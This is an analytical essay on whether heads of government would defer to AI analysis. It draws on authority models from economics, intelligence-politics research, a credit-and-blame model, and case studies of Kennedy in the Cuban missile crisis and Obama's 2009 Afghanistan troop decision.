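# Why national leaders might resist or accept deference to AI analysis

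## What deferring to AI would mean, and why leaders might accept or refuse it

Presidents and prime ministers base most decisions on analysis that other people prepare, such as an intelligence service's view of a foreign army, a treasury forecast, or a general staff's plan with its expected losses. AI systems now supply some of that analysis, and some heads of government ask chatbots questions themselves. Leaders may treat AI analysis as one opinion among several, or they may come to follow it routinely. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, has publicly worried about presidents relying on an AI model.

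Whether a leader follows an adviser depends only partly on the adviser's accuracy. A leader can have reasons to ignore an excellent adviser, such as a coalition that would break up or an upcoming election, and can also have reasons to follow a mediocre one. Because heads of government have had capable AI systems for only a few years, most of what we know about how they are likely to respond comes from the older relationship between leaders and the generals, analysts and ministers who knew more than they did. Economists and political scientists have developed conflicting theories of that relationship.

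### Deference, advisory use and override

A leader *defers* to an adviser, human or machine, when she follows its conclusion because of where it comes from, without finding the reasons persuasive or being able to check them. For example, a prime minister's forecasting system might warn of a run on the banks. If she goes through the assumptions with her finance minister, comes to agree and closes the banks for a week, she has made *advisory use* of the system, because she considered its analysis and then decided on her own judgement. If she orders the same closure because the system has been right before, and nobody around her can explain this particular warning, she has deferred.

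An *override* is a decision against the adviser's conclusion. *Discretion* is a leader's freedom to choose among options without having to justify departing from an analysis. A leader who must publish her reasons whenever she departs from a forecast can still override it, but she has less discretion and will probably override less often.

How often leaders follow an AI's recommendations is weak evidence of deference, because they may simply agree with them. A leader may follow 90 recommendations out of 100 because she already wanted to do those 90 things, a habit researchers call selective adherence. The informative cases are those in which the analysis contradicted what a leader wanted and she could not say what was wrong with it.

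### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain how a person can keep the right to make a decision but lose control of it. They call the right *formal authority* and the effective control *real authority*. One of their opening examples is a country's president, who actually controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

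Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate), who each look into a set of possible projects. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder. The principal's favourite project would bring her a benefit B. The agent's favourite would bring her only αB on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. An informed principal picks her own favourite and can ignore the agent. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a choice of her own would be a blind one and might be ruinous. Before the cost of her own inquiries she can expect

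EB + (1 − E)eαB,

and the agent holds real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Nobody has disobeyed her. She can reverse the proposal whenever she likes, and it is rational for her to leave it alone.

The same expression implies that a little more inquiry is worth (1 − eα)B to her. That is 0.75B with a mediocre adviser, for whom e and α are both 0.5. With an adviser who nearly always knows the answer and mostly shares her aims (e = 0.95 and α = 0.9), it is 0.145B, about a fifth as much. A better adviser therefore gives the principal less reason to find things out for herself, and the less she finds out, the more often she has to approve what the adviser recommends. The model fits AI imperfectly, because Aghion and Tirole's agent is a person with a career and private interests. Much of their paper concerns how a boss keeps such a person working hard, which is not a problem with software.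 But the ministry or company that owns the software does have interests, and it fits the agent's role well enough.

In a crisis, a president could keep the legal right to decide but lose control of the decision. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe a workshop in which they presented technology and regional experts with a blockade of Taiwan. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain the likely consequences. Their scenario could be extended to one in which the AI ranks sending a convoy through the blockade above imposing sanctions. Nobody disputes that only the president may order the convoy, but the AI has drawn on thousands of reports that no one in the room has read, his staff cannot reconstruct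 why it prefers the convoy, and the chiefs of staff want an order by evening. He signs the top option because he fears picking a worse one, so the decision is legally his even though the AI's ranking determined it. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that keeping a human in the loop may not stop the AI from "effectively running the show".

The experts in the room reacted rather differently from this imaginary president. They immediately asked about the underlying system and the reasons for its recommendations, and compared its proposals with the views of the human specialists at the table. They treated the AI as one more source of advice that they needed reasons to trust. This was a discussion among specialists about an imaginary tool, with no president present and nothing at stake, so it can't measure how leaders would behave. But it suggests that people who have time to ask questions don't immediately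 defer to AI.

Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure, but they suggest some indirect signs: whom the decisions benefit, how often the boss overrules the subordinate, and who gets courted in the organisation. They warn that the number of overrulings can mislead, since a subordinate who knows that a project will fail does not propose it. For AI, the best sign may be who gets courted. When ministers and lobbyists begin to court the people who write a system's instructions, some real authority has moved to those people.

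### Why AI might stay advisory

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who spent years consulting for the CIA, argued in *The Politics and Psychology of Intelligence and Intelligence Reform* (2006) that policymakers always say they want the best intelligence but do not, because good intelligence raises doubts and challenges policy. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he explains that leaders have to oversell their policies to win political support, and that they need confidence because they have to live with their decisions. An honest analysis tends to reduce both support and confidence because it points to costs and leaves room for another reading of the facts.

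Coalition-building makes the problem worse. A policy gathers the most support when it appears better than the alternatives in every respect, because people can then support it for different reasons. Jervis's example is the nuclear test ban. Its supporters argued that atmospheric testing endangered public health, that a ban would serve American security, and that inspectors could verify it. Opponents who thought a ban would harm security came to believe that the tests were not a health hazard. These were separate questions, and the answers need not have all favored the same side.

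The case for invading Iraq in 2003 followed the same pattern. It combined the claims that Saddam Hussein was a grave threat, that the war would be cheap, and that a new regime would improve the whole region. American intelligence agencies shared the administration's belief in Iraqi weapons programmes. Friction arose because they did not support its claims about a link with al-Qaeda and the prospects for post-war order, and on those points they were largely right. Jervis does not treat such friction as peculiar to George W. Bush. Bill Clinton's officials also resented analysis that called Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the ousted Haitian president they meant to restore, unstable and unlikely to govern well.

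The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2010), a summary of Jervis's article "Why Intelligence and Policymakers Clash", adds that leaders have a practical reason to appear certain, because doubt at the top can spread to the people who carry out a policy and doom it. Jervis also observes that leaders find their intelligence agencies' weaknesses both troubling and reassuring, since a record of error lets leaders follow their own intuitions and gives them a scapegoat afterwards.

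Jervis did not discuss AI, but if his argument applies to it, leaders can be expected to welcome machine analysis that supports a policy they have chosen and shelve analysis that lays out its drawbacks. More accurate analysis should change this very little. Jervis thinks better analysis of Iraq would have been less certain, and that policymakers would not have liked it more. The argument has a gap when applied to AI, however. Jervis's leaders dislike doubt and awkward trade-offs, but an AI system's owner can have it give short, confident answers. Leaders might like such a system because of those answers, though the same answers should make them wary.

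Leaders may also resist because they distrust experts who can constrain them. Richard Nixon referred to the CIA as "those clowns out at Langley", and Jervis reports that leaders tend to think their intelligence services are incompetent when they do not think they are hostile. This distrust matters because the experts have little power of their own. Richard Helms, whom Nixon removed as head of the CIA, called himself "the easiest man in Washington to fire" because he had no political, military or industrial base. In *The Perils of Politicization*, the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar writes that leaders commonly reach their conclusions early and then focus on mobilising support. An agency that makes this harder risks being accused of pursuing its own policy agenda, and each inconvenient judgement makes the next one riskier to deliver. An AI system has no political or industrial base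 apart from its owner's, and it is easier to replace than a CIA director.

Matt Malis, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, models when an adviser can constrain a leader. In *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2024), a leader picks a defence or foreign minister before a crisis. The minister can advise him in private, and she can protest in public, in the extreme case by resigning, if he acts against the voters' interest. Private advice alone sways only a moderate leader, one who wants to fight when fighting serves the country and otherwise wants peace. The more such a leader already knows, the less the advice affects him. An unbiased minister changes his decision in 40 per cent of crises if his own reading is right 60 per cent of the time, and in 10 per cent if it is right 90 per cent of the time. A leader with a fixed ideological preference ignores private advice unless he fears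 a public protest.

A minister who resigns in protest gives up her influence over later decisions. She will do that only if she thinks the leader won't listen to advice anyway, and the protest hurts the leader because voters can infer this. Malis contrasts two American defence secretaries. James Mattis resigned when Donald Trump announced a withdrawal from Syria and would not hear objections. William Perry disagreed with Bill Clinton over enlarging NATO and considered resigning, but stayed because Clinton had listened to him before deciding otherwise.

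Leaders give something up when they appoint useful advisers. An unbiased minister gives the most accurate advice, but a hawkish one would deter a foreign rival more by leading it to expect a fight. An independent minister keeps an extreme leader closer to the facts, but also makes moderate and extreme leaders harder to tell apart, so a moderate leader loses some of the domestic approval his moderation would have earned. Malis claims that an appointment that improves the accuracy of advice, deterrence or domestic approval always weakens at least one of the others. However, he also finds a narrow range of conditions in which an independent minister helps a leader from a dovish party with both deterrence and re-election.

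An AI system cannot resign and has no future influence to give up, so voters could learn from a leaked record of its advice that the leader disagreed with it, but not whether he listens. On Malis's logic, the leak would be a weaker warning to voters than a minister's resignation, though it could still worry them, particularly if the record showed how often the system had been right. Leaders who distrust constraint should therefore prefer systems that their own staff control, keep the outputs secret, and replace a system whose conclusions have embarrassed them. They should defer least to a system accountable to a parliament or an independent agency, even if it is the most accurate one available.

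A person is also expected to answer for the decision. Jervis illustrates this with a speech that Bush could have given but did not, saying that he had heard the intelligence services, considered Saddam a menace, and was making a political judgement that voters had elected him to make. Jervis thinks such candour is rare because a speech that separates the decision from the intelligence sounds weak. Malis suggests why leaders might want the decision to look like their own. Voters learn less about a leader's character from a wise decision when an independent adviser seems to have steered him towards it, so they give him less credit. Malis's data on defence ministers in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021 fit this loosely. Under leaders from dovish parties, ministers came from the leader's own party in 46 per cent of country-years with a re-election due within two years and 37 per cent of those without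 one. Many other things differ between those years, and Malis presents the pattern as descriptive.

Evidence that people hold machines to a stricter standard is also indirect. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. The experiment was about an enemy's weapon, not a president's adviser. If people strongly expect leaders to take personal responsibility for decisions, leaders would probably play down AI's part in them, especially near elections, and would probably lose support if they admitted to following a machine.

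Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach a similar conclusion through economics, without relying on leaders' vanity or fear. In Georgia Tech's account of their work, a decision consists of data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using what is known to fill in what is not, and judgement means deciding what to do about it in light of goals and values. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, and that when one ingredient becomes easier to obtain, the ingredients used with it become more valuable. Forecasts of a blockade's effects are of little use to a government that has not decided how many lives Taiwan's autonomy is worth. Good data and clear judgement are scarce in war, so they expect armies that rely more on AI to depend more on people.

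This argument gives strong reason to think that human judgement becomes more important, but it does not show that the leader will exercise it. Somebody has to tell a planning system what to count as a loss and how heavily to weigh it. If an official or a contractor does that a year before the crisis, a human has made the judgement, but the president may never have seen it.

### Why leaders might give way

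Speed is the most familiar pressure to defer to AI. A government that takes a day to decide is at a disadvantage against one that takes an hour, and Kathleen Hicks, then the American deputy secretary of defence, argued in 2023 that AI could make commanders' decisions both faster and better. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) expect the pressure to come from the pace of events as a whole. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. They illustrate the effect on leaders by replaying the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has twenty minutes to settle his answer to Khrushchev's ultimatum. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, as saying that if a decision had been required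 within twenty-four hours, the course taken would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Robert Kennedy's remark shows that haste makes for worse decisions. It takes a further step to show that haste makes for deference, and Aghion and Tirole provide one. In their treatment of urgency the agent has made a proposal and the boss can either approve it at once or look into it while its value runs out. If one leaves aside discounting, which hardly matters over a few days, she should approve without checking whenever

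α / (1 − α) ≥ hT,

where T is the time left before a decision becomes useless and h is the chance per unit of time that her own inquiry settles the question. Suppose that her staff have about a one-in-ten chance each hour of getting to the bottom of it (the rate is invented). With the thirteen days of the real missile crisis, she should waive the check only for an adviser whose α is above 0.97. With 31 hours, 0.76 is enough. The adviser is no better than before. She has merely lost the time in which checking would pay.

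If this argument is right, leaders should defer most often in short crises and against rivals known to use AI, and rarely in slow business such as a budget. The Taiwan workshop gives some reason to doubt the premise. Chivvis and Kavanagh came away thinking that AI could slow decisions down, because it produces more material to weigh and authenticate. Leaders would also have to work out whether a video of Taiwan's president under arrest was genuine, or whether a Chinese manoeuvre was a machine's mistake. But one participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that under time pressure, a group with too much confidence in the system may converge on its assessment and sideline experienced people who disagree.

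A leader may also lose control without ever consulting an AI. Ministries draft the papers that reach her desk, and if they use AI to gather the evidence, estimate the costs and sort the options, it has shaped the paper before she reads it. She may think she is relying on her defence minister, but if he relied on his staff and they relied on a system none of them could check, real authority has passed down the chain to the system, even though everyone acted in good faith. Aghion and Tirole's remarks on overload apply here. A superior with formal authority over too many matters lacks the time to learn about each, and ends up endorsing proposals she would have rejected if she had known more. They also observe that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved are usually forced to rubber-stamp it.

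Which ministry gains influence depends on who owns the AI system. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded agencies to build the most capable tools and the tools to reflect their builders' assumptions, so the American Department of Defense could have more influence in a crisis than the State Department. Aghion and Tirole give a reason why the owner might keep quiet about how its system works. When a subordinate's aims are far from his boss's, he does better to withhold information that would help her overrule him. Pillar's account of politicization, the bending of intelligence to serve a policy, suggests the opposite danger, that officials who know what the leader wants to hear will make sure the system produces it. The AI's analysis would then appear in every paper, but the leader would still get her way. If the argument from bureaucracy is right, leaders should receive a narrower range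 of options and override the AI less often, without anyone having decided on either change. Leaders with a second, rival staff should keep more control than those without one.

The remaining pressure to defer would come from the AI's record of accuracy. Jervis notes that leaders in a democracy must at least appear to base their policies on intelligence, but only because the public thinks intelligence is competent, a reputation it gained from the new collection technologies of the 1960s. Pillar writes that intelligence "can make an act of choice appear to be one of necessity". A system with a published record of accuracy would strengthen that effect, because a leader who went against it could no longer plead that the experts are often wrong. Leaders would also lose the scapegoat that Jervis describes. If this is right, leaders should override the system less often as its record improves, and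 those who still do should explain themselves at length. Where nobody keeps score, or the scores are secret, accuracy should add very little to an adviser's influence.

### A model of credit and blame

Simple algebra shows how much depends on who is watching. Suppose that a leader and an AI system disagree and that exactly one of them is right. Let p be the chance that it is the AI. A leader who follows the AI earns credit Cf if it proves right and blame Bf if it proves wrong. A leader who overrides it earns credit Co if he was right to do so and blame Bo if he was not. He can then expect pCf − (1 − p)Bf from following and (1 − p)Co − pBo from overriding. If he cares about nothing except credit and blame, he follows when

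p > (Bf + Co) / (Bf + Co + Cf + Bo).

A leader who cared only about being right would follow the AI whenever p was above 0.5. The table shows how far credit and blame can move him from that threshold. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Cf | Bf | Co | Bo | He follows if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.67 |
| A public record of the override raises the blame for a wrong one | 4 | 10 | 10 | 26 | 0.40 |
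| The leader can pass the blame to the machine | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Voters give no credit for following a machine | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.77 |
| Voters resent a leader who followed a machine into error | 4 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Nobody outside learns what the machine advised | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 0.50 |

The starting values describe a political culture that admires independence. A leader who follows the AI gets little credit when this works and much blame when it fails, while one who successfully overrides it builds a reputation. With these values, the leader rejects a system that has a 60 per cent chance of being right.

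If a log of the disagreement becomes public, every failed override becomes a story about a president who had been warned. Bo rises from 6 to 26, and the threshold for following the machine drops to 0.40. When p is 0.45, the machine is more likely wrong than right, but the leader's average loss is 3.7 if he follows it and 6.2 if he overrides it. He therefore follows it, even though the machine has not improved. An auditor who insisted on the log to make leaders take good advice more seriously would have made this one follow advice that was probably wrong.

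The last row matters because much advice to heads of government is secret. If the public sees only whether a decision turned out well, a leader gets the same credit or blame whether or not he followed the advice. The distortion then disappears, and a leader who cares only about his reputation behaves like one who wants to be right. One drawback of secrecy is that nobody can check whether he listened.

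The model leaves out a good deal, including that real leaders care how things turn out. If being right is worth a further 50 to this leader whichever way he decides, the threshold of 0.67 falls to 0.54 and the threshold of 0.40 rises to 0.47, so a leader who cares strongly about the outcome is harder to sway in either direction. The leader also has to know p, and if nobody can check the system, he has only its past record to go by, which may be a poor guide to a crisis unlike the earlier ones.

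The largest omission is that an actual leader can influence whether a disagreement with the AI arises at all. He can decline to ask, ask in private, consult a second system in the hope of a better answer, or have his staff revise the first system's instructions until it agrees with him. The worse the consequences of an open override, the more useful these quieter methods are to him, so a low count of overrides may only reflect his skill in using them.

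## How Kennedy and Obama handled military advice

On 19 October 1962, three days after learning that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, John F. Kennedy switched on a tape recorder in the Cabinet Room and asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, for their views. He later rejected their recommendation. Most decisions to overrule advisers are documented only in memoirs by people with reputations to protect, but this recording was made before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

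### Cuba, October 1962

The Chiefs had met at nine that morning and agreed to recommend a massive surprise air strike on Cuban military targets, according to *The Presidential Recordings*, an edition of the tapes by the historians Timothy Naftali and Philip Zelikow (2001). They disagreed about invading the island. Earle Wheeler, the army chief, told Kennedy that combining a surprise strike, a blockade and an invasion carried the lowest risk, while Maxwell Taylor, the chairman, had little enthusiasm for invading. None of them argued for relying on a blockade, which Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, predicted would lead "right into war" and called "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich".

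Kennedy worried most about Berlin. The United States and its allies held the western half of the city, which lay deep inside East Germany. He thought that if he bombed Cuba, the Soviets would probably take Berlin by force, and his only reply would be nuclear weapons, which he called "a hell of an alternative". The Europeans cared a great deal about Berlin and hardly at all about Cuba, so they would blame trigger-happy Americans for losing the city. He admitted that a blockade was unsatisfactory too, since the Soviets could blockade Berlin in return. But it might keep the crisis from escalating to nuclear war, and he wanted to keep "some degree of control".

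Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that if America did nothing about Cuba, nobody would believe its promises about Berlin. LeMay, another of the Chiefs, expected no reprisal as long as Kennedy told the Soviets he would fight for Berlin. Kennedy didn't believe him, because he could not imagine the Soviets doing nothing after the United States destroyed their missiles and killed a lot of Russians.

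This was a disagreement about Soviet politics, and Kennedy had at least as much information about that as the generals did. He had talked with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, the evening before. On military questions he mostly accepted the Chiefs' judgment. When Wheeler asked whether he agreed with them about what to do if military action became necessary, he said "Yeah". So he overrode the generals only on whether to attack and let them decide how.

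Kennedy was also less settled than he sounds on the tape. Naftali and Zelikow think he came out of the meeting less sure of the blockade. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had switched overnight to favouring an air strike, and Kennedy asked him to keep that option open. His advisers spent the day at the State Department in two teams, one planning the blockade and the other the attack. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*, Taylor told the Chiefs that Robert Kennedy had warned of accusations of another Pearl Harbor, and the heads of the air force and navy agreed they could accept a 24-hour delay to inform the allies.

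The next day Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued for a blockade. According to the National Security Council's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting*, he said it would cause the least trouble with the allies and avoid a sudden attack that might provoke the Soviets into a general war. Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational in the meantime, but he chose the blockade. By then his own defence secretary had given him a worked-out alternative, so he was not alone against the experts.

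### The lesson of the Bay of Pigs

Eighteen months earlier, Kennedy had approved a plan that his experts supported, a CIA proposal to land a force of Cuban exiles and bring down Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs reviewed it in early 1961. Their *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, since published by the State Department, gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". The same memorandum contained many reasons for doubt. The exiles numbered 1,004, against a Cuban army of 32,000, and their riflemen had never practised a landing. The Chiefs thought the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or the exiles received substantial reinforcements. After the defeat, McNamara told investigators that the Chiefs had considered the chances marginal throughout but "still wanted to give it a try", according to the State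 Department's *Memorandum for the Record*.

The CIA and the Chiefs both backed the plan, but the Chiefs had taken most of their facts from the CIA, so their agreement added much less support than it seemed to. The Chiefs wrote that their view of the exiles' fighting quality rested on second- and third-hand reports, and that the air strikes should work if the CIA was right about Cuba's air defences. Similarly, three AI systems that draw on the same intelligence reports may agree only because they share the same mistakes.

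Kennedy drew a harsher conclusion. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked in his White House, recalled in Time that Kennedy "had contempt for the Joint Chiefs" afterwards. In Schlesinger's *Foreword* (1999) to Robert Kennedy's memoir of the missile crisis, the president says he will advise his successor to watch the generals and not to assume that their opinions on military matters are worth anything just because they are military men. In May 1961 he went to the Pentagon and apparently lectured the Chiefs on their duty to give him undiluted advice. They responded with "icy silence", according to the official history quoted in JFK Facts' *Official Pentagon history*.

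It is hard to say how far this explains October 1962. Schlesinger was a loyal friend of Kennedy's, and nobody mentions the Bay of Pigs in the meeting of 19 October. Kennedy also had a more recent grievance. Less than three weeks earlier, troops had been slow to reach a riot at the University of Mississippi, and he had complained on tape about the army's boasts of "split-second timing". He was perhaps unfair to the Chiefs over the Bay of Pigs, because they learned too late that the White House had cancelled some of the air strikes in the plan they had endorsed. When a leader alters an adviser's plan and it fails, the failure is weak evidence about the adviser, though the leader may give it too much weight.

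### What nobody in the room knew

Soviet officers and archives have since shown how much the Americans had missed. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University, counts 98 tactical nuclear warheads that the Soviets brought to Cuba for use on the battlefield, though some were still at sea when the Chiefs met Kennedy. American intelligence detected none of them. Almost 43,000 Soviet troops were on the island, but McNamara later remembered the CIA telling him there were about 10,000. Analysts had also mistaken nuclear cruise missiles for conventional ones meant for coastal defence. Some of these missiles were 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo. Admiral George Anderson, the navy chief, had assured Kennedy that his forces could protect the base.

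The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion of Cuba even if nobody used a nuclear weapon, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. On 2 November Taylor told Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nuclear weapons were not used. He added that if they were used, there was no experience from which to estimate the losses.

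Accounts differ on who could have fired the warheads. The Los Angeles Times (1992), reporting on the Havana conference that year where a Soviet general revealed them, said the decision rested solely with the Soviet commander in Cuba. In the National Security Archive's more careful account, Moscow drafted an order giving local commanders that authority, but the defence minister never signed it, and on 27 October Moscow forbade them to use the weapons without permission. Several officers insisted that they had received the authority orally. The Archive still concludes that the Soviets would very probably have used the warheads against a landing. Their response to an air strike alone is less certain, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* considers a nuclear attack on Guantánamo likely.

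These weapons make Kennedy's override look very good, but he did not know about them either. He had feared a reprisal in Berlin, and the worst danger turned out to be in Cuba. He did well because he allowed for retaliation that nobody could specify, while LeMay was confident there would be none. The blockade wasn't safe either. During it, the American navy dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo, and one of the three officers whose consent was needed refused to fire. The case gives some support to overriding experts who are confident about an opponent's reactions, but much less to trusting a president's instincts in general.

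An AI model given the same photographs and reports in 1962 would presumably have missed the warheads too. Its forecast might have been usefully better calibrated than LeMay's, but skill at prediction could not have supplied the missing facts.

### Afghanistan, 2009

Barack Obama had less freedom than Kennedy in responding to military advice. He took office in January 2009 with the war in Afghanistan going badly, and soon approved 21,000 more troops. General Stanley McChrystal took command there in June. At the end of August, he warned Washington in a confidential assessment that the mission would probably fail without more forces, and that the insurgency might become impossible to defeat if the allies did not regain the initiative within a year.

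On 21 September, while Obama was still deciding the war's aims, the Washington Post published McChrystal's assessment. After that, sending few troops or none would look like ignoring the commander's written prediction of failure. Ten days later, taking questions after a speech in London, McChrystal dismissed a narrower strategy aimed mainly at terrorists, close to the one Vice President Joe Biden was proposing in private. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, publicly reminded officers and civilians to give the president their advice "candidly but privately".

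McChrystal offered a choice of roughly 10,000, 40,000 or 85,000 additional troops. The smallest number would have allowed little beyond training Afghan forces, and the army could hardly have supplied the largest. That left 40,000, the number McChrystal wanted. General James Cartwright, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped develop a smaller plan of about 20,000, reportedly against the chairman's wishes.

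Generals who control a president's options can move his decision away from what he prefers. Suppose, for illustration, that a president would most like to send 15,000 troops and dislikes every other number in proportion to its distance from 15,000. His generals let him choose only between their plan and sending nobody. Sending nobody misses his preferred number by 15,000, so he will accept any plan up to 30,000, twice what he wanted. If refusing the generals would also bring public criticism that he dislikes as much as missing his preferred number by another 5,000, he will accept up to 35,000. He has kept all his formal authority, and nobody has lied to him or disobeyed him. A real president can demand a new option, as Obama did, but he needs somebody with the staff and standing to develop it.

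Obama announced at West Point on 1 December that he would send 30,000 troops and begin to withdraw them in July 2011. NATO allies promised about 7,000 more, so McChrystal got most of what he had asked for. Mara Karlin, who served six defence secretaries, discusses the decision in *Shaping National Security Decisions* (2026), a review of political scientist Elizabeth Saunders's book *The Insiders' Game* (2024). Karlin describes the result as a middle ground between the military's strategy and Biden's, and says Obama chose it over his own preferred approach because he thought he needed the backing of the national security establishment. In Saunders's account, Obama held a meeting where he made all the main participants read the strategy and agree to it. They were to object then or give it their "wholehearted support" afterwards.

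In return for the troops, Obama got the date and this demand for public loyalty. He had also campaigned on Afghanistan as the war worth fighting, so what looks like surrender to the generals may partly have been conviction. Mathew Burrows, a former CIA analyst who reviewed Saunders's book alongside Karlin, doubts that Obama had to compromise at all. Obama's party controlled both houses of Congress and later passed his health-care law without any Republican votes. Saunders argues that Obama worried less about Congress than about keeping his own team together, above all Gates, whom he had inherited from George W. Bush.

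Kennedy could argue with his generals in secret. Burrows cites Schlesinger's observation that Congress played no role in the decision on Cuba and that its leaders heard about it only afterwards. On the tape, Kennedy worries about how long the secret can hold. If someone had leaked the Chiefs' recommendation on 19 October, he might have faced Obama's problem, with nuclear weapons involved and days to decide instead of months. LeMay hinted at this problem when he remarked that many citizens would think a blockade a weak response to missiles that Kennedy had publicly promised not to tolerate.

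Biden lost the argument in 2009 but prevailed as president. In April 2021 he ordered all American troops out of Afghanistan, although senior commanders had favoured keeping about 2,500. The Afghan government collapsed in August, and a bomber killed 13 American service members during the evacuation. In September two generals, Mark Milley and Kenneth McKenzie, told the Senate under oath that they had favoured keeping the 2,500. Their testimony made it harder for Biden to say that nobody could have known, but it probably accounts for little of the steep fall in his approval rating that summer. Voters had watched the evacuation on television, and a new wave of Covid was spreading at the same time.

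### What an override costs

Survey experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the generals' opinion. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) drew on nearly 12,000 interviews with national samples of Americans. They asked about possible military interventions abroad and varied whether respondents first learned what senior officers thought of them. Hearing that the officers opposed an intervention made people more opposed to it, and hearing that the officers supported one raised support, but by less. They conclude that senior officers can "nudge" opinion under certain conditions, which is a much weaker effect than turning the country against a president.

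Kennedy, Obama and Biden all wanted to do less than their generals advised. A general who complains about such a president is endorsing the use of force, which sways the public less than opposing it does. If these results carry over to real disputes, the public should punish a president more for starting a war that the generals oppose than for refusing one that they want. Obama's fear of his generals then seems excessive, at least insofar as he was worried about voters.

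Saunders thinks that the main limits on a leader's decisions about war come from three groups of insiders, whom leaders fear more than voters: presidential advisers, legislators and military officials. Most citizens know little about a war until politicians and officers start to argue about it. In one survey she cites, only 8 per cent could say how many combat troops America had in Iraq in 2012. Insiders can withhold resources, such as votes for another part of the president's programme, or impose what she calls informational costs by telling the public or one another that a policy is failing. A leader who expects this bargains with them beforehand. He may change the size or length of a mission, or give an important adviser something else the adviser wants. Lyndon Johnson faced this kind of pressure when the Joint Chiefs pushed him for missile defence.

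Her theory explains why it is so hard to see what a president gives up to override military advice. If the bargain succeeds, nobody resigns or testifies, and the concession is part of the policy itself, in this case perhaps 10,000 or 20,000 soldiers whom Obama would rather have kept at home. This also makes the theory hard to refute, since a president who changed his mind could equally arrive at a compromise.

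Insiders sometimes want less force than the president does. Karlin retells Saunders's account of Lebanon, where Ronald Reagan wanted a deeper intervention in 1983 than his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, or the Joint Chiefs did. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, Weinberger apparently failed to carry out Reagan's orders to loosen the rules on using force. Reagan withdrew the marines early the next year. Karlin thinks the caution of Reagan's military advisers helped the United States cut its losses, although it is alarming for a defence secretary to ignore orders.

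### Whether overriding an AI would cost as much

A language model has no military rank, constituency or career. It cannot stall like Weinberger or take questions at a public event, as McChrystal did in London. The argument that ignoring it would still hurt a president politically depends on the people around him. In 2009 McChrystal's written assessment damaged Obama once the newspapers and his opponents had it. An AI's analysis would be just as easy to leak, and its precision would make it more damaging. McChrystal warned in general terms of probable failure, whereas a planning system might have put the chance of failure at 70 per cent on a particular date, next to the option that the president chose. A president would also find it harder to dismiss a general who quoted this figure as someone who always wants more troops.

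Other research suggests that much of a general's influence would not carry over to AI. Golby and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating which beliefs an effect works through, and found that officers move public opinion mainly by changing how legitimate a mission seems, and less by changing how likely it seems to succeed. An AI might plausibly persuade the public about the odds of success, but it is much harder to see why its approval should make a war legitimate. In *Do Soldiers Get a Say*, a study of France, Israel, Britain and the United States, support for an operation depended on whether people believed that soldiers favoured it. Respondents thought that willing soldiers fight better and cared whether the soldiers had consented to the danger, but neither reason applies to software.

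Party loyalty could further weaken a machine's influence. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) compared how different messengers moved American opinion on international issues. On some issues even experts with no stated party changed people's minds, but on others only a message from a party did. An AI model resembles an expert with no party, at least until voters associate it with its owner's politics. It would then have its best chance of changing minds on issues that are not yet partisan, and a war that is going badly is usually partisan already.

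Ignoring an AI should do a president less political harm than ignoring a general, unless a general agrees with the AI. In that case, the harm could be greater than from overriding the general alone, because the general can give the objection legitimacy and use the forecast to make it precise. This is an inference from research on human messengers, and voters may turn out to admire a president who defied a computer. But it suggests that leaked forecasts will be most worrying when an influential person already has a reason to quote them.

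Leaders could respond by collecting endorsements. Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013), in *Listening to the Generals*, worried that politicians who learned how officers affect opinion would seek their public backing and so politicize the military. They recommended that officers testify to Congress more often, since they would have to give their views there in a measured setting. A president who can try one AI system after another will get a favourable analysis far more easily than a general's endorsement. If the earlier analyses are saved, Congress could ask to see them.

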